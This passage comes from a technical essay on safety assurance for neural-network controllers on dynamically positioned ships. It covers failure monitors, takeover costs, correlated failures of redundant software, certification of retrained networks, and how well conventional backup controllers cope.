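Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found a similar problem in their robot tests. All 262 failed runs lasted until the 220-step time limit, while successful ones ended sooner, so a monitor that only counted steps could separate the two perfectly. They scored monitors by the chance that a failed run would get a higher alarm score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The monitor that tracked the robot's hand scored 0.979 over whole runs, but only 0.637 over the early part of each run. High detection scores are therefore weak evidence unless the test has ruled out clues like run length.

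Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably show whether the controller had gone wrong, because a network can cope with conditions outside its training. In the boat simulation by Batista and colleagues, for example, the learned controller coped with a larger shift in the centre of mass than it had met in training. A strict monitor might have taken control away from it unnecessarily.

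The opposite error, missing a real fault, is more dangerous. A network may have learned the wrong response to ordinary conditions, perhaps because its simulator modelled the thrusters badly, and its input would then look normal. A false satellite position that stayed close to the target would also look normal.

### Reading the network's own uncertainty

Another group of monitors looks for signs of uncertainty in the network's output. If the network can produce several commands for the same situation, the monitor can sample a number of them and measure how much they differ. Eight commands between 195 and 205 kN would suggest low uncertainty, while eight spread between −300 and 400 kN would suggest high uncertainty.

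Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this method with eight samples at each check. They also tested a small second network that reads the main network's internal values and predicts whether the run will fail. They set each monitor's threshold on one group of runs so that it would sound in 5% of successful ones, and then tried it on new runs:

| Monitor | What it reads | False alarms in new runs (target 5%) |
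|---|---|---|
| **Time since progress** | Movement of the robot's hand | 7.0% and 7.3% |
| **Disagreement between samples** | Eight possible commands | 2.3% |
| **Failure predictor** | The network's internal values | 26.5% |

The failure predictor ranked runs well from safest to riskiest, but its threshold did not carry over to new runs. The comparison puts the predictor at a slight disadvantage, because its new runs involved new tasks, while the other monitors were tested on the same basic tasks as before. But a ship also has to work in places where nobody has tuned its monitor. A threshold set in the North Sea might cause many false alarms off Brazil, where the waves and currents are different.

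Disagreement between samples produced few false alarms, but it can't detect a network that is consistently wrong. If all eight samples are the same wrong command, such as 300 kN to the east, the network looks certain and the ship still goes the wrong way. The crew most needs to catch this kind of mistake because every other signal looks normal too.

Nesti and colleagues suggest combining uncertainty estimates with checks for unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated inputs, but leave this for future work. Zheng and colleagues want learned components to report "unknown" when their uncertainty is too high, which would be useful when the network's uncertainty estimate does rise as its output becomes less reliable.

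For a DP ship, the physical state seems the best basis for an automatic takeover, since only a monitor that checks it can detect a failure when the network shows no sign of trouble. The other monitors could warn the crew early, for example as a yellow condition in the ship's operating guidelines.

### Why most takeovers may be needless

Even an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the time it sounds, if real failures are rare. Suppose a monitor makes one check an hour for 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, and the learned controller really fails at one of those checks. The monitor catches 99% of failures and gives a false alarm at 0.1% of the healthy checks:

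justified takeovers = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

needless takeovers = 9,999 × 0.001 = 10.0

share justified = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10.0) = 9%

Only about one takeover in eleven is justified. The crew would see a needless one roughly every six weeks.

Improving the learned controller lowers the share of takeovers that are justified. If retraining made failures ten times rarer, the number of needless takeovers would stay about the same, and only about one takeover in 100 would be justified. The crew would then have even less reason to trust the monitor, although the ship would be safer.

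Checking more often also means the monitor needs a lower false alarm rate per check. A check every second would mean 36 million checks in 10,000 hours, so keeping false alarms to ten would allow only one per 3.6 million checks. In practice the requirement would be less strict, because a false alarm often lasts many seconds but counts as one takeover.

### What a needless takeover costs

On a diving ship, a takeover might send the divers back to the bell and end the day's work. It would also switch the ship to a less precise controller, and frequent takeovers could wear the thrusters. The crew might start to assume that every takeover was a false alarm.

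The designers of Auto GCAS took this last problem seriously. They ranked its requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions", and Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot indicated during development that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false pull-up. Pilots can switch it off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

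With lift doors, by contrast, Hobbs and colleagues note that failing to detect a person in the doorway is serious, while reopening the doors when nobody is there does very little harm. An unnecessary takeover on a DP ship could also do little harm if the conventional controller took over smoothly and the divers could carry on working. If every takeover stopped the dive, the ship would be closer to the F-16.

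In the arithmetic above, the monitor catches 0.99 failures and causes ten needless takeovers. As a rough test, it is worth having if a missed failure does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless takeover, which is easily true when a diver's life is at risk.

The robot tests had much lower stakes, because a failed run only wasted time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured costs in resets, where one reset is the cost of stopping the robot and setting it up again. They assumed that a typical successful run costs a tenth of that. For the monitor that watched the robot's hand, with one of the networks, the false-alarm rate at which it would break even was:

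failures per success × saving per failure ÷ cost per false alarm = 0.159 × 0.079 ÷ 1.24 = 1.0%

Its actual rate was 7.3%, so the robot would have done better with no monitor. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have been worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than about 3% of successful runs. With the two networks at full strength, none of the monitors clearly saved money. When the researchers made one of the networks fail more often, the failure predictor saved money in three of six evaluations.

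Part of the penalty for using a monitor came from the response to the alarm. When an alarm triggered a short scripted recovery instead of a full reset, the penalty fell by a factor of 3 to 13. This is a good reason to make takeovers on a ship as smooth as possible, although the monitors still weren't worthwhile in these tests.

A designer who can't make takeovers less disruptive can make them rarer by loosening the threshold, which lets the learned controller deviate further before the monitor reacts. The table shows the possible effect in the earlier example with one real failure in 10,000 checks. The detection rates in the second and third rows are invented.

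| Threshold | Failures missed | Needless takeovers | Share of takeovers justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tight** | 1% | 10 | 9% |
| **Looser** | 10% | 1 | 47% |
| **Very loose** | 50% | 0.1 | 83% |

The monitor in the bottom row would miss half of the real failures, but the crew would think it was the best one because it would rarely interrupt them and would usually be right when it did. Nobody would notice the missed failures in normal work, because a real failure happens only about once in 14 months.

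Waiting for a second alarm before switching removes many false alarms but delays every justified takeover. Doubling the delay quadruples the distance the ship travels.

When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds purely to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response had a threshold so loose that the monitor never raised an alarm in the new runs.

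## Do the single-failure rule and failure analysis still work?

The single-failure rule can still work if analysts treat the learned controller as one part that may give any command. But the rule doesn't measure how often the learned and conventional controllers would fail on the same job, which could be far more often than expected from their separate failure rates.

Planning for one failure at a time makes sense when the ship consists of parts that fail separately, such as pumps and generators, when analysts can list the ways each part can fail, and when two failures rarely happen together.

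Suppose a ship can hold position on either of two generators. Each fails once every 2,000 hours on average, and a repair takes 10 hours. One or the other fails about every 1,000 hours, and the chance that its partner fails before the repair is finished is 10 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5%. The ship therefore loses both about once every 200,000 hours, or 23 years. That figure is right only if the failures are independent, which they wouldn't be if water got into a fuel system that both generators share.

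### Why the list of failure modes runs out

An analyst can list the ways a valve can fail, such as sticking open, sticking shut or leaking, but can't make a similar list for a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The analyst could change one weight and watch what happens, but there is no correct value to compare it with, and a bad command usually comes from thousands of weights acting together. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, includes the "non-separability of particular system behaviour" among the problems of verifying AI.

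The same report defines a systematic failure as one with a deterministic link to its cause, which engineers can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. A network that pushes the wrong way whenever the tide turns quickly has a systematic failure, unlike a worn bearing, which is a random hardware failure. The network's fault is there on delivery, and the same inputs trigger it every time. According to ISO/IEC, engineers know a great deal about avoiding systematic failures in ordinary software. But they write that software to a specification, whereas a learned system gets much of its behaviour from data.

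Another failure may also cause such a fault. If half the thrusters stop, the ship starts to respond to commands in a way that may never have appeared in the network's training data, and the network could then give a bad command as a result.

Engineers could still list possible failures by analysing the training instead of the weights. ISO/IEC's report has a section on applying process FMEA, a failure analysis of the steps in making something, to training. For a DP network, for example, the simulated thrusters might respond too quickly, the training data might contain no fast-turning tides, or the reward might give too little weight to heading. Engineers can check for each of these, but they will still miss the mistakes that nobody thought of.

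### One block that may output anything

The alternative is to avoid relying on analysis of the network's internals. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that nobody can currently understand AI components well enough to rule out faults in them. They recommend guarding such components with simpler systems and making only weak assumptions about the AI's behavior. They note that this resembles older methods for using off-the-shelf software, or "software of uncertain pedigree", in critical systems. Bansal and colleagues also make no assumptions about the network's internal design.

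In a ship's FMEA, the network would then need only one row:

| Part | Failure to assume | What keeps the ship in place |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned controller** | Any command at any time, or none | The monitor and the conventional controller |
| **Monitor** | Takes over needlessly | The conventional controller |
| **Monitor** | Doesn't take over when it should | The learned controller, until it gives a bad command |
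| **Conventional controller** | Stops, or has a wrong estimate of the current | The learned controller, with an alarm |
| **Position references** | Several agree on a false position | Possibly nothing automatic |

A monitor that can't take over is a hidden failure because the ship behaves normally until the network gives a bad command. The ship then has two failures at once. Owners could install a second monitor or test the first one regularly, but they can't leave monitor failures out of the analysis just because they trust the network less.

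Bloomfield and Rushby note that this approach needs well-defined safety requirements, because without them nobody can recognise an error. DP suits the approach because its position limit is a number. They also warn that many guards themselves need AI to perceive their surroundings. A self-driving car's guard may have to recognise other vehicles, but a DP monitor can rely on conventional position references.

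Analysts must still decide whether a bad command uses up the single failure that the ship is supposed to survive. Take the ship from the earlier examples, with 500 kN of thrust in any direction, a steady 200 kN from wind and current, a monitor that needs 8 seconds to switch, and a 10-metre limit:

| What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| **Half the thrust is lost** | 250 kN remain against 200 kN, so the ship holds position |
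| **The network pushes at full power with the current** | The ship moves 7.5 metres |
| **Both** | The ship moves 14 metres |

The ship passes both single-failure tests but goes past its limit if the failures happen together. A thruster failure could cause the bad command, so it would be wise to adopt a stricter rule than the IMO's and assume that the network may misbehave during any other single failure.

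### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Two failures are independent if knowing about one says nothing about the chance of the other. The chance of both is then the product of the two separate chances:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails)

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using the 27 student programs mentioned earlier. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

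Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Each case required 241 results, which they compared with those of a separate reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its results was wrong.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed in about 127 of the million cases. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two cases eight programs failed together. The paper's statistical test gave a score of 100.51, and any score above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

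Shared teachers don't seem to explain the result, because each common fault in the first analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Four programs compared cosines instead of angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes one. The program by the student with the most real-time programming experience shared several faults with others.

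The experiment covered only one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that using multiple versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

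The question is topical again because AI has made programs so cheap to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with creating many versions from one specification. If a single language model writes them all, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did, so a shipowner shouldn't count five such backups as five independent ones.

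### Hard cases make failures coincide

The theory behind this is older than the published journal results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that would fail on input x. For two programs picked at random:

chance that one program fails = average of θ(x)

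chance that both fail = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is that square plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications. Otherwise, programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when their programmers work separately.

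They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, under the other 60%, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

The effect is small for the coins because the two conditions are so similar. It is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few inputs. In another example, an average program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and no program fails on about 99% of inputs. An engineer who assumed independence would order five versions to get a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion inputs, but would need 17 under Eckhardt and Lee's model. The 17 is only an illustration, because they had little data and had to make up the distribution of hard inputs.

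The same arithmetic applies to a learned controller and its backup. Suppose each would fail in 1% of operations if it were in control. Independence predicts that both would fail in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of operations. But suppose 5% of operations are hard, and each controller fails in 15% of those. To reach 1% overall, each must fail in about 0.26% of the rest:

failures of one controller = 5% × 15% + 95% × 0.26% = 1%

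both fail in a hard operation = 5% × 15% × 15% = 0.1125%

both fail in another operation = 95% × 0.26% × 0.26% = 0.0007%

both fail, in total = 0.11%

That is eleven times the prediction, or about one operation in 900 instead of one in 10,000. This calculation still assumes the two controllers fail independently within the hard operations. If some hard operations are harder than others, the true rate is higher.

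Three-quarters of the network's failures happen in hard operations, so that is mostly when the backup has to take over. Overall, the backup has an 11% chance of failing when it takes over. An owner who tested the conventional controller in ordinary weather would see it fail 1% of the time and trust it far too much as a backup.

### Severe weather and shared sensors

Severe weather is probably the most common source of hard operations for a ship, because it affects both controllers at once. Limits on when to work are therefore very valuable. If the crew in this example never worked in the hardest 5% of operations, both controllers would fail together in 0.0007% of the others, about 160 times less often than before. Halving the network's failures in all conditions would only halve the joint rate.

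But the crew can avoid only the hard operations they recognise. They can see bad weather coming, but a false satellite position may look normal. Suppose a shared false position makes both controllers fail in 0.1% of operations, and their other failures are independent. If each still fails in 1% of operations overall, both fail together in about 0.11%, the same as in the weather example. A different type of position reference might change that figure, but a better backup controller would hardly affect it.

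A learned and a conventional controller may do better than the student programs because engineers build them in such different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions made by different methods. They showed that different methods make joint failures less likely, and that in theory the versions can do even better than independence. The formula becomes:

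chance that both fail = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ measure how hard an input is for each method. The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the network's 15% failure rate applies in one twentieth of operations and the conventional controller's applies in a different twentieth. They then fail together in about 0.005% of operations, half the rate expected if their failures were independent.

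The boat simulations by Batista and colleagues give some reason to expect such a difference. A shifted centre of mass caused many failures for the conventional controller but few for the learned one. An unfamiliar current might do the opposite. But neither controller can hold the ship in wind too strong for the thrusters, so some operations will always be hard for both.

Nobody seems to have measured the joint failure rate for a pair of DP controllers, and measuring it at sea would be difficult. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% per operation, an owner would need about 30,000 operations without a joint failure, which would take 82 years at one a day. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical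 software requires. Simulation is much faster, but if engineers use the simulator that trained the network, the simulator's errors will affect the test too.

### No plug to pull

When a DP crew disconnects a network cable in a proving trial, the ship loses the same signals as it would if the cable broke. But testers can't make a learned controller issue a wrong command by unplugging something. Disconnecting its computer only tests what happens when the commands stop, which is the easiest failure to detect. To produce a real wrong command, testers have to find the conditions that trigger it, and if engineers already knew those conditions, they would probably have fixed the controller.

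Testing a network on every combination of inputs would take far too long. Ten inputs, each tested at ten levels, give 10 billion combinations, and a simulator that checks 1,000 a second would need 116 days. With 20 inputs, it would need about three billion years. Some networks also depend on the order in which inputs arrive, which adds more cases to test. ISO/IEC's report lists limited test coverage as a verification problem, along with the lack of a specification written in advance. Without a specification, the tester might not know which command was right in an unusual combination of wind and current.

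Testers can still deliberately replace the network's output with a wrong command, such as full thrust towards the position limit, a frozen output, or one whose error grows slowly. Jäger and colleagues did something similar when they reversed their robot's steering. These substitutions test the monitor, the changeover and the conventional controller well, and they would fit easily into the existing proving trials. They don't show how often the conventional controller will need to take over from the network.

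The weather during the trial also matters more than it does when testing a pulled cable. In the earlier example, the same fault moved the ship four times as far with 300 kN of wind and current as in still water. A successful trial in a calm fjord would therefore be weak evidence of how the ship would behave in the North Sea in winter. Engineers could use the trial to check their simulation of the ship, and then simulate worse conditions.

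One advantage of systematic faults is that they repeat. If the ship records every input and the network's internal state, and the network's output has no random element, engineers can replay a failure ashore as often as they like and test every later version on the same case. After the *Bibby Topaz* accident, by contrast, investigators never found a definitive cause for the jam.

### Does a retrained network need new approval?

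Under the IMO's 2017 circular, a ship's DP certificate lasts at most five years and becomes invalid if the owner makes significant changes to the DP system without the flag state's approval. Like-for-like replacements don't need approval.

The circular doesn't define "significant", and the rule on certificates refers to "equipment, fittings, arrangements". An owner might argue, weakly, that new weights are none of these, or that they simply replace the old ones. A replacement pump is meant to behave like the old one, but people retrain a network to make it behave differently.

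The owner has a better argument if the FMEA treats the network as one block. If the analysis already allows for any command from the network, retraining doesn't change the network's row. The flag state could then let the owner replace the network as long as its commands stay within agreed limits.

Somebody would still have to check where the new version fails. Suppose retraining reduces the network's failure rate in ordinary operations from 0.26% to 0.1%, but raises it in hard ones from 15% to 17%:

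network's overall failure rate: 5% × 17% + 95% × 0.1% = 0.95%, down from 1%

both controllers fail: 5% × 17% × 15% + 95% × 0.1% × 0.26% = 0.128%, up from 0.113%

The network has improved on average, but the ship has become less safe. ISO/IEC's report warns that continued training on common cases can make a model neglect rare but critical ones.

Approval is even harder for a controller that keeps learning at sea, like the one Martinsen and colleagues tested. ISO/IEC writes that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the system gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. An owner could avoid this by keeping the network fixed at sea, retraining it ashore on recorded data and installing the new version only after it passes the old tests.

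### Current guidance from ISO/IEC and DNV

ISO/IEC's 2024 report is informative and sets no requirements. It says that mature safety standards don't yet cover AI and that some forbid its use. The report covers the arrangement proposed for ships, in which safety functions without AI protect equipment that AI controls. It has sections on switching after detecting a problem, keeping a system within safe limits, and redundancy and diversity.

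A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, should turn this into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the scope of Part 1 again includes conventional safety functions that protect an AI system. Engineers are supposed to use it with existing safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series also covers how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Neither part seems to have been published yet.

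DNV, which certifies DP ships, also publishes *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), a recommended practice for AI in general, not a DP rule. It sets requirements for the process of gathering evidence that a system is trustworthy. In a presentation on the practice, *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (2025), Hafver gives retraining as an example of why this process has to continue throughout a system's life.

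When it launched its AI guidance, DNV wrote that a certificate normally valid for three to five years "could be invalidated with each collected data point". That warning is fair for a controller that learns at sea but too strong for a fixed network, which changes only when somebody installs a new version, although the ship and its working conditions may still change.

DNV (2026) repeated in March that one-time assurance is not enough for AI, and called for real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. Its practice also divides the evidence into modules, so that each company can support its own claims and state what it needs from the others. On a DP ship, the monitor's supplier might promise that the ship will stay within 10 metres if the changeover takes no more than 8 seconds and the force from wind and current stays below 260 kN. The company that retrains the network would then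 have to show that the new version doesn't slow the changeover, and the crew would have to monitor the wind and current. If the owner installs a new network every month, the annual DP survey will come too late to check most versions.

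## Can the conventional controller finish the job it is handed?

The conventional controller usually doesn't have to finish the job. It only has to hold the ship until the crew can end the work safely. But it may be able to do that only in milder conditions than the learned controller can handle.

This problem hardly arises with ordinary DP computers, because the standby normally does the same task as the computer it replaces, equally well. In these systems, the worst-case failure reduces the available thrust. When a conventional controller takes over from a learned one, every thruster still works, but the conventional controller uses them less effectively.

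The IMO asks owners to produce capability plots, which show the wind and current a ship can withstand with everything working and after the worst-case failure. A ship with a learned controller would need another plot, showing what it can withstand under the conventional controller with every thruster working. Engineers would have to test that controller in simulation and at sea, because they couldn't work out the plot from thrust alone.

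### Weather in which only one controller can cope

Take a 10,000-tonne ship with 800 kN of thrust in two equal groups. Wind and current come from the same direction and push with a force, in kilonewtons, of:

force = 0.5·V² + 200·U²

Here V is the wind speed and U the current, both in metres per second. After the worst-case failure the ship has 400 kN of thrust left, so consequence analysis lets it work in wind and current forces up to 400 kN. Suppose the learned controller can hold position in all of those conditions, but the conventional one corrects too slowly in gusts and exceeds the position limit once the force passes 250 kN, even with all 800 kN of thrust available.

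| Current | Strongest wind, learned controller | Strongest wind, conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 28 m/s | 22 m/s |
| **0.5 m/s** | 26 m/s | 20 m/s |
| **1.0 m/s** | 20 m/s | 10 m/s |
| **1.2 m/s** | 15 m/s | Can't hold position in any wind |

In a 1 m/s current and a 15 m/s wind, the ship holds position under the learned controller but has no working backup. The usual alarm wouldn't reveal this, because it covers only the "predefined worst-case failure" (IMCA, *DP Consequence Analysis*, 2022), typically the loss of a switchboard or a group of thrusters.

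The owner can keep the ship within the conventional controller's limits or accept that the ship will sometimes work without a backup. Suppose that in 10,000 hours the force is below 250 kN for 8,000 hours, between 250 and 400 kN for 1,200, and above 400 kN for 800. Keeping to the conventional controller's limit of 250 kN gives up 1,200 of the 9,200 hours the ship could otherwise work, or 13%.

An owner who bought the learned controller to hold position more precisely then keeps most of the benefit, because the network can do that in mild weather too, but one who bought it to work in rougher weather loses nearly all of it. A reasonable compromise would be to use the extra 1,200 hours only for jobs in which a loss of position does little harm, as owners already do with class 1 ships.

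### Where can the job stop?

How much the backup must do depends on whether the job has a safe stopping state, meaning a condition the system can stay in without further skilled control.

| System | Safe stopping state | What the backup has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Car** | Stationary, preferably off the road | Brake for a few seconds |
| **Cooling plant** | Running on fixed, conventional settings | Keep the plant cool, perhaps at a higher cost |
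| **Supply ship at a platform** | Hose disconnected, ship outside the safety zone | Hold position, then move away |
| **Ship above divers** | None until the divers are back in the bell | Hold position the whole time |

A car can also make its backup's job easier by driving more slowly. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the safe side is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the laser scanner and the software. A low obstacle is therefore certain to show up only at short range, and the car has to be able to stop within that range. If the range is 50 metres, the car takes 1 second to react and it brakes at 6 m/s², its speed v must satisfy:

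v × 1 + v²/(2 × 6) ≤ 50

The highest safe speed is 19 m/s, or 69 km/h. A learned driver that could manage 100 km/h has to stay within this limit, but the car can still make its journey. A ship can't slow the wind, but it can reduce the force by turning its bow into the weather, if the job allows.

A plant is easier still to back up if its old settings work. Google's data centres could return to their conventional cooling rules at any time. In such cases the backup can do the same job as the learned controller, but less efficiently. Malaniya and colleagues describe fallbacks of this kind, including a robot-arm controller that wastes energy and a delivery-routing method that ignores fuel costs. The Japanese chemical plant that adopted learned control had no such fallback, because its existing automatic methods couldn't manage the process. Returning to them would not have put the plant in a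 safe stopping state.

Above divers, even stopping the thrusters is dangerous, as the zero commands on the *Bibby Topaz* showed.

### How long does the backup have to last?

The backup has to work only for the time needed to safely terminate the operation. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report on safe termination of DP operations* cites 16 reported losses of position between 2014 and 2018 and the growing use of batteries as reasons to pay more attention to this time. The regulator commissioned a study from DNV GL on how to estimate it (Town, Karlsen and Hogenboom, 2019, *Safe Termination of DP Operations using Battery Hybrid DP Systems*).

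A less capable controller is like a battery, in that it can replace the main system only for a while. On some ships, a battery supplies the thrusters after a generator fails. DNV GL's rules require an alarm when the remaining energy would not last for a set minimum time, which the operator can't reduce below the lowest accepted value. Conventional ships sometimes have a time limit after a failure too. For example, equipment may overheat later if the cooling of a thruster room isn't fully redundant. Class societies have often accepted such designs when the crew would have an hour or more to react.

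Town and colleagues recommend defining the event that starts the timing and the safe state that ends it, then listing every task in between. Each task consists of detecting the event, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and doing it. The analyst gives each task a duration and notes which tasks can overlap. The total has to include the time before anybody reacts, and DNV GL's rules allow the consequence alarm a delay of up to five minutes.

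Suppose the alarm takes 5 minutes, the crew needs 5 to decide, and the divers need 35 to reach the bell, which makes 45 minutes. The force from wind and current is rising by 100 kN an hour, and the conventional controller can cope with 250 kN:

rise while the crew stops the work = 100 × 45/60 = 75 kN

force at which to start stopping = 250 − 75 = 175 kN

A supply ship that needs only 10 minutes could continue until the force reached 233 kN. The diving ship couldn't start work in a current of 1 m/s, because the current alone exerts 200 kN.

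Estimates of these times tend to be too short because operators are often optimistic, especially about events they have only trained for or discussed. Town and colleagues therefore advise analysts not to tell operators beforehand how much time is available, and to base the estimate on an average operator instead of the best one. Ending the work can also make the controller's task harder. If the ship has to turn, for example, the wind may catch it from the side, and a conventional controller that could cope on the old heading might fail on the new one.

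### Learning to lean on the override

The pendulum tests by Phan and colleagues suggested that an override can hide a network's mistakes during training unless the training program penalises them. A network that never learns to correct those mistakes depends on the override.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) looked for this effect in 880 trained networks. The team repeated each set-up with ten random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance events in training, then tested every network 100 times and compared results with the override on and off.

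One task was to balance a pendulum. The others were to dock a spacecraft, in two or three dimensions, by coming within 20 metres of another craft at less than 0.2 m/s. The override enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer. The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm and a Simplex override that simulated its backup controller:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training? | Override on | Override off |
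|---|---|---|---|
| **Pendulum** | No | 100% | 100% |
| **Docking in 2D** | No | 92% | 34% |
| **Docking in 2D** | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| **Docking in 3D** | No | 50% | 44% |
| **Docking in 3D** | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that networks "sometimes" become dependent on the override, partly by chance, since the same set-up gave different results with different seeds. Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out. The networks that performed most consistently had trained with no override and a penalty for breaking the safety limits. A DP network that learns in a simulator could train that way too, since a simulated collision does no harm. The override is needed in training mainly if the network learns at sea.

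*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which simulated robots were trained to reach their goals without hitting each other. With one standard learning method, robots trained with a safety filter collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. The filter had also kept them away from near-collisions, so they had little experience of the situations in which they most needed to act well.

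Their remedy was to train the network only on the commands the robots had actually carried out, and to add artificial near-collisions labelled with the filter's response. Robots that saw only their surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter. Those that saw the whole scene still collided in up to 8% of episodes in the hardest setting. Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage for robots whose speed the controller can set directly:

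furthest intrusion into the safety margin ≤ ν/α

Here ν is the largest amount by which the network exceeds the approach speed the filter would allow, and α is the filter's gain. If ν is 0.02 m/s and α is 0.1 per second, the robot never goes more than 0.2 metres past the edge of its margin, however long it runs. A heavy ship can't change speed instantly, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly.

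*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) treats a learned controller's dependence on a safety filter as harmless if the filter is always on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network trained and used with the same filter eventually performs as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind, provided the filter prevents every violation and intervenes no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also calls it "critical" to keep the same filter, because its robots learn strategies that avoid needless interventions.

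An override can also improve the result. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the override and its penalty made controllers perform worse on three simulated tasks. They needed new commands up to 1.84 times as often, and on two tasks the system also strayed considerably further from its target.

On a DP ship, though, a takeover may end the dive, so a network that relies on takeovers can disrupt work even when it is safe. This reliance also makes a faulty monitor more dangerous, because the network's next bad command may come within minutes instead of months. The filter will also change if it accounts for lost thrusters or stronger currents. Engineers should therefore test the network in simulation with the override off, and count how often the override intervenes when it is on.

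### Taking over at the worst moment

Failures cluster in hard conditions, so takeovers do too. In the ship example, suppose the learned controller fails once per 10,000 hours when the force is below 250 kN and once per 1,000 hours between 250 and 400 kN. The rougher weather makes up 13% of the working hours but accounts for 60% of the failures (1.2 out of 2.0), and the conventional controller can't take over successfully in any of those cases.

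The monitor adds to the difficulty by switching late. Hamilton and colleagues found that Simplex overrides were good for training because they intervene only at the last moment, which leaves the network free to explore. But a late switch also means that the backup takes over near the limit, with the ship already moving the wrong way.

Suppose the ship is 6 metres off target and moving outward at 0.6 m/s, while wind and current push it outward with 200 kN. A controller that uses all 800 kN of thrust slows the ship at 0.06 m/s² and stops it 9 metres off target, inside a 10-metre limit. A gentler controller that uses only 500 kN slows it at 0.03 m/s² and stops it at 12 metres, outside the limit. Both would pass a trial that began with the ship at rest on its target, so the trial should start from the worst state in which the monitor might hand over.

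### Out of practice

If the conventional controller can't control the vessel, the operator has to steer by joystick, and operators get little practice at that when the automatic system is good. In the earlier example of a monitor that makes hourly checks, the learned controller had a real failure about once every 14 months. If four operators take turns on watch, each would face a real failure about once every five years.

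There is little evidence on how quickly DP operators lose their skill. In the most relevant experiment, reported in *The Use of Simulators for the Emergency Response Training of Dynamic Positioning*, Katakura, Saito and Takemoto gave nine working operators four emergencies in a Japanese simulator. All nine coped with a failed thruster, a loss of satellite positioning and a sudden request to approach a structure. In the fourth emergency, a gusty wind of 10 m/s, two hit the structure and five failed to hold position for the required ten minutes or so.

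Two of the nine operators had collisions, both less than four minutes after the wind picked up. Both had pushed the joystick the wrong way. Katakura and colleagues link the collisions to late changes of mode and too little use of the joystick. Only one of the nine consulted the capability plot, which would have shown what the ship could withstand.

Katakura and colleagues conclude that the time since training affects performance, and recommend compulsory retraining after nine years. Their results support this only weakly. One of the two operators who collided with the structure was a captain who had trained less than four years earlier. The operator who had gone longest since training, almost nine years, avoided the structure but didn't hold position for long enough. One of the five operators with formal training collided, as did one of the four without it. With so few people, the experiment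 can't distinguish operators who lost the skill from those who never had it. It does show that holding a DP job doesn't guarantee that someone can steer by hand in an emergency.

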